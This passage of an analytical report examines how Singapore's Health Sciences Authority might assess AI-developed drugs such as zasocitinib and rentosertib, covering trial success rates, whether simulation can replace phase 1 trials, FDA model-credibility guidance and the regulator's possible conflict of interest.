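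The evidence for zasocitinib is much stronger. It blocks TYK2, a protein involved in the inflammation that causes psoriasis. In two phase 3 trials, about 70% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo.

Takeda also compared the drug directly with deucravacitinib, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that blocks the same protein, TYK2. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, Stein Gold (2026), who led the trial, reports that 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib. She attributes the gap partly to differences in how selectively the two drugs block TYK2. Selectivity is a property of the molecule, so better design could plausibly explain some of the benefit. The trial can't show whether that benefit is due to machine learning, since chemists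 might have found an equally selective compound without it.

The FDA has accepted Takeda's application for priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Europe's regulator is also reviewing the drug. As of November 2026, AIAIAI.FYI listed no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval. Takeda's drug is the closest to approval, though its discoverers are reluctant to call it an AI drug.

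GB-0895, an antibody that patients would receive by injection every six months, is further behind. Its two phase 3 trials should each enrol 786 people with severe asthma, and the main results are due in late 2028 or early 2029.

### Failures and success rates

BenevolentAI, a British company, used its AI software to develop BEN-2293, an ointment for eczema. In a phase 2a trial in 2023, the ointment proved safe and well tolerated but did not relieve itching or inflammation better than a placebo.

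Other candidates stopped earlier. Exscientia discontinued its cancer drug EXS-21546. Verge Genomics used AI to identify VRG50635, a candidate for the nerve disease ALS, but it did not get beyond an early-stage trial. Most conventional candidates fail too, so the question is whether AI-developed drugs fail less often.

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), the most cited study on the question, reports that 21 of the 24 drugs that had completed phase 1 were successful (88%), as were four of the ten that had completed phase 2 (40%). The FDA's figures for drugs in general are about 70% for phase 1 and 33% for phase 2.

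The phase 1 result is promising, but it has at least two possible explanations. AI may be good at designing molecules that the body tolerates, or companies may have chosen easier projects, such as new compounds for well-understood targets. "Success" in phase 1 also depends on whether the company decides to continue, and a young company with one important drug has a strong reason to do so.

The phase 2 figure shows no clear advantage. With only ten drugs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Buntz likewise puts the rate at roughly 40% for both AI-originated and conventional drugs, and Bilodeau warns that the phase 1 advantage may not last. A company usually learns in phase 2 whether its theory of the disease is right. A better molecule doesn't help if the theory is wrong, so AI will have to become better at choosing targets to raise the phase 2 success rate much.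 There are too few phase 3 results to give a meaningful rate, and counting or excluding zasocitinib would change it considerably.

### What phase 1 measures

In his March speech, Ong said AI revolutionises drug development because simulated data from the laboratory can replace "early phase clinical trials", which are slow and expensive. Taken literally, this means a company could skip phase 1 and perhaps the first trials in patients.

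No AI-developed drug appears to have replaced early human trials with simulation. The nearest case is baricitinib, an arthritis drug that BenevolentAI used its software to identify as a possible COVID-19 treatment in early 2020. Researchers soon tested it in large trials of hospital patients. They could skip a new phase 1 trial because arthritis patients had already taken the drug for years, which provided the human data they needed.

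In a typical phase 1 trial, a few healthy volunteers take a very small dose or a placebo. If nothing goes wrong, another group takes a larger dose, and so on, until side effects appear or the dose is as high as patients are likely to need. Regular blood samples show how much of the drug gets into the blood and how quickly the body removes it. The company then knows roughly which doses are tolerable and how often patients should take them.

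Models can predict part of this. One common kind represents the organs as compartments connected by blood flow, and uses laboratory data to calculate how a drug moves between them. But a moderate error in one input can change the prediction a lot. For example, a model might predict that the body removes half of a drug every six hours. With one pill a day, only 6% of a dose would be left when the patient takes the next, so the drug would hardly build up. If the liver in fact clears the drug four times more slowly, half of each dose is left the next day. After about a week, the average amount in the body will be four times what the model predicted. Blood samples from a few volunteers on a low dose would reveal the mistake before anyone took a dangerous amount.

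A reaction that nobody has thought to put in the model is even harder to predict. In 2006 six volunteers in London suffered multiple organ failure within hours of receiving an antibody called TGN1412. Their dose was about one five-hundredth of what monkeys had tolerated. Human immune cells responded to the antibody in a way the monkeys' cells had not. A model trained on the animal data would probably also have predicted that the dose was safe.

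Rentosertib is a milder example. Two phase 1 trials in volunteers suggested it was safe, but seven patients in the next trial stopped taking it because of liver problems. The patients were ill and took the drug for up to 12 weeks, and some also took nintedanib, which can itself harm the liver. The phase 1 trials did not reveal the extent of the problem even with real volunteers, so it is hard to see why a regulator should accept simulated ones instead.

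Ong may have used "early phase" to mean only laboratory research before human trials. If so, he is largely right, because Insilico and others use software to reduce the number of compounds they make and test. Models can also shorten phase 1 by helping researchers choose a better starting dose or rule out doses that are too low to be useful. But he then said that HSA "will accept such applications for registration", so a company could take him to mean that simulated data are enough. That reading would be hard to reconcile with his promise, in the same paragraph, to judge AI-developed drugs as rigorously as others.

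The industry's own view is closer to the conventional one. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* argues that none of the advances in AI matter unless phase 1 to 3 trials show that the drugs are safe and effective, even though few companies would gain more than Insilico from being allowed to skip a trial.

### Where regulators accept modelling

Regulators accept models in place of some studies. Dose selection is the best-established use. In 2021, for example, the FDA approved giving the cancer drug cetuximab every two weeks instead of every week, mainly because models predicted similar amounts of the drug in patients' blood under both schedules. Regulators also accept simulations in place of some studies of how two drugs interact.

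In both uses, developers usually fit or check the model with measurements from people who have taken the drug. The cetuximab model had to predict the effect of a new dosing schedule for a drug that doctors had prescribed since 2004. That is much easier than predicting the effect of a new molecule on the first person to take it.

Computer models can also replace some animal tests. The FDA Modernization Act 2.0, a US law passed in December 2022, removed the requirement to test every new drug on animals and allows alternatives such as computer models and human cells grown in the laboratory. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal testing for antibodies and some other drugs, partly by using AI models of toxicity. The scientific case for this is good because animals are imperfect models of people, as TGN1412 showed. But if computer models replace animals, phase 1 becomes more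 important because it will be the first test in a whole living body.

Simulation could eventually take over more of phase 1. Developers could help find out how much by publishing their models' predictions, including expected blood levels and side effects, before each trial begins. Otherwise, a company could present only the predictions that turned out well. If the published predictions proved accurate for several dozen new drugs, regulators could reasonably allow smaller trials for similar ones.

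### What faster discovery and better odds are worth

To illustrate where AI would help most, suppose that discovery takes 3.25 years conventionally and 1.25 years with AI, the midpoints of Insilico's ranges. Assume also that laboratory and animal safety tests take one year, phase 1 one year, phase 2 two years, phase 3 three years and the regulator's review one year.

The FDA's figures for the share of drugs that pass each phase are 70% for phase 1, 33% for phase 2 and 25% to 30% for phase 3. If we take the midpoint of 27.5% for phase 3 and assume regulators approve 90% of the drugs that reach them, a drug entering phase 1 has a 5.7% chance of approval (0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 × 0.90).

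| Scenario | Years from start to approval | Approvals per 100 drugs entering human trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional development | 11.25 | 5.7 |
| Faster discovery | 9.25 | 5.7 |
| Faster discovery, and phase 1 success a fifth higher (84%) | 9.25 | 6.9 |
| Faster discovery, and success a fifth higher in all three phases | 9.25 | 9.9 |
| Faster discovery and no phase 1 | 8.25 | 5.7 at best |

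The FDA's phase 3 figure may be too low. A 2021 study by BIO, the US biotechnology trade group, found a rate of about 58%. Using 55% instead of 27.5% would double every number in the last column but would not change how the scenarios compare.

Faster discovery saves two years, which is valuable to patients and investors. It doesn't make any single drug more likely to work, though a company could use the saved time and money to try more candidates. Better odds in phase 1, the only improvement with much evidence so far, add about one approval per 100 drugs. Even a perfect phase 1 record would raise approvals only from 5.7 to 8.2 per 100. Doubling the phase 2 success rate would raise them to 11.4, so choosing better targets is probably worth more than designing safer molecules.

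Skipping phase 1 saves one more year but doesn't improve the drugs. Of 100 drugs, the 30 that would have failed in phase 1 would go on to phase 2, raising the number of failures there from 47 to 77. Phase 2 trials are larger and more expensive, and the people in them are already ill. If a few of the unsafe drugs also passed phase 2, they would reach trials with thousands of patients.

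## How HSA would assess an application for an AI-developed drug

No company may supply a new drug in Singapore until HSA registers it, whether a chemist or a program came up with the molecule. HSA does not appear to have a separate procedure for AI-developed drugs. Two short official statements, from March and May 2026, set out its policy on them.

### The two statements

In his March speech, Ong listed what HSA would have to do with such an application:

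- examine the AI model
- validate the data pipelines, meaning the steps that collect, clean and transform the data
- ensure that the data sources are transparent
- evaluate the quality, reliability and reproducibility of the drug.

Most of this list is about software, and only the last item is about the drug. Oddly, that item leaves out safety and efficacy (whether the drug works). Ong can't have meant that HSA would ignore them, since he promised the same rigour as for conventional drugs. In drug regulation, quality usually refers to properties such as purity and strength, and reproducibility presumably means that every batch is the same.

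The second statement, *Regulatory Framework for AI-Developed Drugs and Implications on Clinical Trials* (2026), is the Ministry of Health's answer to a parliamentary question. The MP Yip Hon Weng asked whether the ministry had studied if AI-developed drugs could shorten or bypass clinical trials and, if so, how their approval would differ. The ministry replied that AI-developed drugs must meet the same international standards of quality, safety and efficacy as other drugs. It added that HSA's approach is in line with that of agencies such as the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which have outlined principles for using AI in drug development.

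The reply doesn't mention trials, although MOH could have simply answered "no". MOH may have wanted to avoid ruling out the models that already replace some studies of conventional drugs. But a company can't use the reply to justify skipping a trial that a conventional drug would need.

On 12 October Ong told a conference that HSA was "developing regulatory guidance" on AI in drug development, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore working towards attaining top-level WHO recognition for vaccines* (2026). By early December HSA appeared not to have published the guidance, and neither HSA nor MOH had announced an application for an AI-developed drug. HSA may still have received one, because companies often keep their applications confidential.

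### Routes to registration

The length of HSA's review depends mainly on who has already approved the drug. HSA has long used the target times in the table, which exclude time spent waiting for the company to answer questions.

| Route | Which drugs qualify | Target in working days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | Drugs that no regulator has approved | 270 |
| Abridged | Drugs that at least one regulator has approved | 180 |
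| Verification | Normally, drugs that at least two of HSA's reference agencies have approved | 60 |

The reference agencies are six foreign regulators whose assessments HSA relies on most. China's regulator is not one of them, but its approval is enough for the abridged route, as Singapore's Ministry of Health confirmed in *HSA's Regulatory Pathways for NMPA-Approved Medicines* (2026). Life-saving new treatments for critical public health needs in Singapore, such as cancer or infectious diseases, also qualify for priority review.

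If China is the first to approve rentosertib, the lung fibrosis drug, Insilico could use the abridged route in Singapore. If the United States and Europe both approve zasocitinib, the psoriasis pill, Takeda could probably use the verification route and get HSA's decision in about three months.

The shorter routes are poorly suited to Ong's list. In a verification review, HSA relies heavily on another agency's assessment. If the FDA never examined the software used to help choose zasocitinib, its reports will not cover that software. HSA would then have to examine the software from scratch during its shortest review, or not examine it at all.

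HSA also shares reviews with the four other regulators in the Access Consortium. One agency might assess the manufacturing data while another assesses the trials, and each then makes its own decision. Chua wrote in March that almost 40 new active substances had been approved this way, with faster median rollout times. This could work well for AI because one agency with good machine-learning specialists could examine a model for all five, though the other four might then repeat its mistakes.

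A company can ask for advice long before it applies. In December 2025 HSA and the UK regulator began piloting the Regulatory Innovation Corridor, which offers early, informal advice from both at once. In October Ong said the corridor could speed up access to treatments that use AI in drug development and clinical trials. Until HSA publishes its guidance, asking the agency is probably the best way to learn what it wants.

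HSA's ordinary rules for drugs, which would apply to rentosertib as they do to any other pill, already cover much of what Ong called quality, reliability and reproducibility. A company registering a new active ingredient has to show that the factory making it follows good manufacturing practice. Since January 2026, a company that lacks this evidence for an overseas factory can ask HSA to inspect the site, according to HSA's *Regulatory Updates for Therapeutic Product Registration (effective 16 Jan 26)* (2026). Since June, applicants have also had to declare that they know of no quality defects that would require changes to their manufacturing data, according to HSA's *Regulatory Updates on Therapeutic Product Registration (1 April 2026)* (2026).

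### The principles that MOH cites

MOH was presumably referring to the ten principles that the FDA and EMA published together in January 2026. In EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026), several of the ten are very general, for example that AI should follow ethical values and relevant standards. Others ask companies for something more specific:

- They should define the AI's context of use, meaning its role and scope.
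- They should document where the data came from and how they processed them, so that others can trace and verify each step.
- They should validate the AI in proportion to the risk, and test how people work with it as well as the software.
- They should keep monitoring it for model drift.

Bleifer (2026) notes in *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* that the principles are "not formal industry guidance", though he expects them to signal later rules. A company must validate its model, but the principles don't set a minimum accuracy.

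Ong's points about data sources and pipelines closely match the FDA and EMA's principle on documentation, so he may have been summarising their text. But the agencies wrote their principles for AI that generates or analyses evidence in laboratory and animal studies, trials, manufacturing and monitoring after approval. They left out the discovery of the molecule, which Ong did not exclude.

### The FDA's seven steps in one example

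The FDA gives much more detail in *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a draft from January 2025. It proposes seven steps for showing that a model is credible, meaning that people have good evidence to trust its output for a particular purpose:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including any other evidence on the same question.
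3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to show that the output is credible.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for this use.

Model risk in the third step has two parts. Model influence is how much the model's output counts compared with the other evidence. Decision consequence is how much harm a wrong decision could do.

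One of the FDA's examples is a hypothetical drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to predict each person's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory results, so that low-risk participants can go home. The FDA rates the model's influence as high, because the model alone would determine who goes home. It also rates the consequence of a wrong decision as high, because someone could have the reaction away from medical help. The FDA applies only the first three steps to this example. The table adds three variations.

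| Arrangement | Influence | Consequence | Model risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model alone determines who goes home, and the reaction can kill | High | High | High |
| A doctor also examines everyone after six hours and can keep them in | Lower | High | Medium |
| The model alone determines who goes home, but the reaction is a brief rash | High | Low | Medium |
| A doctor also examines everyone, and the reaction is a brief rash | Lower | Low | Low |

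Every row involves the same software. The doctor's examination does not lower the consequence in the second row, because the FDA rates the harm from a wrong decision separately from how the company uses the model.

Suppose that 20 of the new trial's 400 participants (5%) will have the reaction. The company tests the model on an earlier trial that it did not use for training, in which 40 people had the reaction. The model rates all 40 as high-risk, but with so few cases, the true share of missed reactions could still be about 7%. One or two of the 20 people could therefore have the reaction at home. The FDA wants confidence intervals with every performance estimate, which would show this uncertainty.

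If the evidence is too weak at the seventh step, the FDA says the company can add other kinds of evidence, test the model more rigorously or give it more data, introduce controls that limit the harm, change the modelling approach, or revise or abandon the proposed use. In this example, the easiest option may be to keep everyone for six hours, which makes the company less dependent on the model without improving it. If 80% of reactions begin within that time, the expected number of reactions at home falls from about 1.4 to 0.3.

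Before the 2025 draft, the FDA's drug centre handled more than 500 submissions with AI components between 2016 and 2023, according to the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. The same source lists the January 2026 principles and still calls the 2025 document a draft. No final version appears to have followed. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. A final version may also have a different title, because a presidential order now has the FDA (2026) write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Even a final version would not bind the FDA, companies or HSA.

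### Why inspect the AI that found the molecule?

The FDA's draft doesn't cover AI used for drug discovery. A good argument for this is that by the time a company applies for registration, researchers have tested the molecule directly. The breathing tests in rentosertib's phase 3 trial would be just as informative if Insilico's software had picked the drug's target by luck. Regulators likewise don't ask chemists to validate the hunch that led to a conventional drug.

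Inspecting the discovery software would also be slow and perhaps pointless. A company may have used it ten years before applying and replaced it several times since. The company may regard the software as a trade secret, and may apply in another country first if HSA insists on seeing it.

Ong promised in his speech to be technology-neutral, but contradicted this by saying "This means HSA has to examine the AI model", since a conventional drug has no such model. If HSA inspects discovery software, AI-developed drugs face an additional test that provides little evidence of whether they are safe.

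Knowing how software chose a molecule might still help reviewers see which dangers to look for. If a company trained its program to find molecules that bind tightly but not to predict liver damage, HSA might ask for more liver tests. However, companies test new drugs for liver damage anyway, and a trial revealed rentosertib's liver problems.

Reusing data is a more serious concern. A company might have a model search a phase 2 trial for the kind of patient who responded best, then present the same patients' results as proof that the drug works for that group. Given enough characteristics to search, a model will find a group that did well by chance. HSA would need to know about the search to discount the result. The model's output is now part of the evidence for the drug, so the model is more than a discovery tool.

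HSA could separate the two uses by asking whether the case for the drug would be weaker if the AI's output were removed from the application. If so, HSA has a reason to examine the model.

| What the AI did | What could happen if it was wrong | Should HSA examine the model? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranked targets or generated the molecule | The drug fails its tests, as most candidates do | Normally no |
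| Predicted toxicity in place of an animal study | Volunteers get a dangerous dose | Yes |
| Measured scarring on lung scans during a trial | The trial gives the wrong result | Yes |
| Simulated how patients would have done on a placebo | A useless drug looks effective | Yes, very closely |
| Checked how full the vials were | Patients get too little or too much | Yes, but less if staff also measure a sample |
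| Drafted the text of the application | Reviewers read a mistake that they can check against the data | Normally no |

In its other example, the vial check, the FDA rates the model's risk as medium because volume matters a great deal but the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch. Drafting is outside the FDA's scope as long as it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of the studies.

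Under this test, HSA learns very little from the label "AI-developed". It might not need to inspect any software for an AI-designed drug with ordinary trials, but it would for a conventional drug if the company had used AI to read the scans in its main trial. This is a more convincing version of technology neutrality than the one in the speech. HSA's guidance could adopt it by applying Ong's software checks to every drug, but only to AI that produces evidence. His October remarks referred to AI throughout drug development, so it is unclear whether HSA plans to limit the checks in this way.

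### Whether HSA is open to simulated data

Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent attorneys, told clients that HSA "appears amenable to validation through laboratory-generated simulated data". This is a natural reading of Ong's claim that simulated data can replace early trials, but MOH's later answer to Parliament does not support that reading.

The FDA's framework also makes the strong version of the firm's reading implausible. If a company used a simulation instead of a phase 1 trial to show which doses are safe, the model's influence would be as high as possible because nobody would have taken the drug. A wrong answer could also kill someone. For a new kind of molecule, the best evidence that the model is credible would come from people who have taken the drug, which normally requires phase 1. If the model proves inadequate, the FDA's first remedy is to add other evidence, which again leads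 to a trial.

Regulators already accept models in place of some animal tests and other studies. If HSA follows the FDA, as MOH says it does, it will probably accept them too, but a company should ask HSA which tests a model can replace before it cancels any.

Marks & Clerk also links AIHGle 2.0's discussion of machine learning and its risks to the validation of AI-developed drugs. Those guidelines do not cover drugs, so a drug company that based its application on them would be using the wrong document. The firm suggests that applying first could be an advantage. It might be, because the first applicant could influence how HSA works, but that company would also have to guess what HSA's examination of a model would involve.

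### HSA's economic role

HSA's review has to be rigorous, but the government also wants HSA to help the industry grow. In the March speech, Ong gave HSA a role that is "economic in nature". Later that month, Chua wrote that HSA was "expanding its mandate beyond regulations to support industry development". HSA has advised researchers and start-ups through an Innovation Office since 2018, according to BioSpectrum Asia's *HSA is adopting a forward-looking 5P Strategy to tackle challenges*, and it now also has an industry development arm.

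Ong gave the best argument against this when he told the same audience why Singapore's public hospitals do not promote medical tourism, although it could bring in money and jobs. He said that hospitals find it difficult to pursue economic growth and look after the population at the same time, and that "Something has to give". In his view, promoting medical tourism would split resources, distract managers and lead hospitals to cherry-pick patients. He then said that healthcare could promote growth outside clinical care, but did not explain why a regulator would avoid the same problems.

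Similar problems could arise at HSA. Advising one company leaves reviewers less time to check another company's trial data. Senior managers have to think about investment as well as side effects. HSA could also cherry-pick by using its planned priority track for the products that matter most to industry instead of those that patients need most.

Singapore made S$13.9 billion of biopharmaceutical products in 2023, mostly for export. Ong wants HSA and the Economic Development Board, which seeks manufacturing investment, to make a joint offer to foreign companies. If a company were deciding whether to build a factory in Singapore while HSA was reviewing its drug, the country might lose jobs if HSA rejected the drug. HSA's reviewers would know this, and it could influence them even if nobody put pressure on them.

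The comparison with hospitals has limits, because a medical tourist occupies a bed that a local patient could have used, whereas registering a good drug sooner helps both patients and the company. Early advice can also prevent a badly designed trial, which would waste the time of everyone in it.

HSA's economic value also depends on its strictness. Foreign regulators refer to its approvals because they trust them, and a company gains little from an approval that nobody else respects. Ong called trust, integrity and credibility the "common currency" of this work.

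This is a strong argument, but the benefits and harms come at different times. A minister can announce a new factory within months, while a drug's rare side effects may take years to appear. HSA's reputation could also survive one generous decision, so the need to protect it doesn't guarantee strictness in every case. The first approval of an AI-developed drug would be especially tempting because it would attract worldwide attention, and Ong has already said he would welcome an application "in the near future".

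### Safeguards against a conflict of interest

In October Ong said that Singapore would simplify the path from research to patients without compromising the independence or rigour of each regulatory process. One planned change starts in early 2027, when HSA expects to begin approving selected lower-risk phase 3 trials in 15 days instead of 30, AsiaOne reports. This fits Ong's promise because it shortens the wait before a trial starts without shortening the trial or reducing the evidence the company has to produce.

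Since January, when a company supports its application with an expert clinician's opinion, the clinician has had to declare in writing that they have no conflict of interest. This requirement does not cover HSA's own staff, whose conflict would come from HSA's two roles.

The law that Parliament passed in September does not separate those roles either. MOH keeps responsibility for policy, while HSA takes over more of the regulatory work, starting with a transfer of MOH staff and functions due in November, according to Yap. AsiaOne's *HSA's new role allows responsive, future-ready healthcare regulatory system* (2026) reports that Rahayu Mahzam, the minister of state for health, told Parliament that the reform should be judged by whether it protects patients better. That is the right measure, but the reform leaves HSA responsible for both attracting companies and judging their products.

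HSA's board could supervise that division. The opposition MP Dennis Tan questioned a change to the minimum quorum for board meetings while HSA's powers were growing, according to CNA's *Dennis Tan on Health Sciences Authority (Amendment) and Other Matters Bill* (2026). The quorum matters because board members are well placed to notice if promotion begins to affect reviews.

HSA also works directly with companies it regulates. The programme for its October conference, published in Duke-NUS's *HRC 2026* (2026), lists a pilot in which HSA and the drug company AstraZeneca use AI to develop regulatory reports. Better reports could save both time, but HSA should publish what it learns so that AstraZeneca's competitors can benefit, and keep the staff who run the pilot away from decisions on AstraZeneca's drugs.

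The same rule would be useful for the whole industry development arm. Its staff could explain requirements and arrange meetings but take no part in registration decisions, and HSA could set them no targets for the number of approvals. HSA may already work this way internally, but it does not appear to have published such a rule. HSA could also state in its public summary of each approval which AI output it relied on and whether the company had received early advice.

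Other regulators are probably the strongest check on HSA. If HSA approves a drug that the FDA and EMA reject, everyone can see the disagreement and ask for the reasons. This check is weakest when HSA is the first regulator to decide, which is also when the commercial reward is greatest. For an AI-developed drug on the full route, HSA could ask another member of the Access Consortium to assess the AI evidence independently before deciding.
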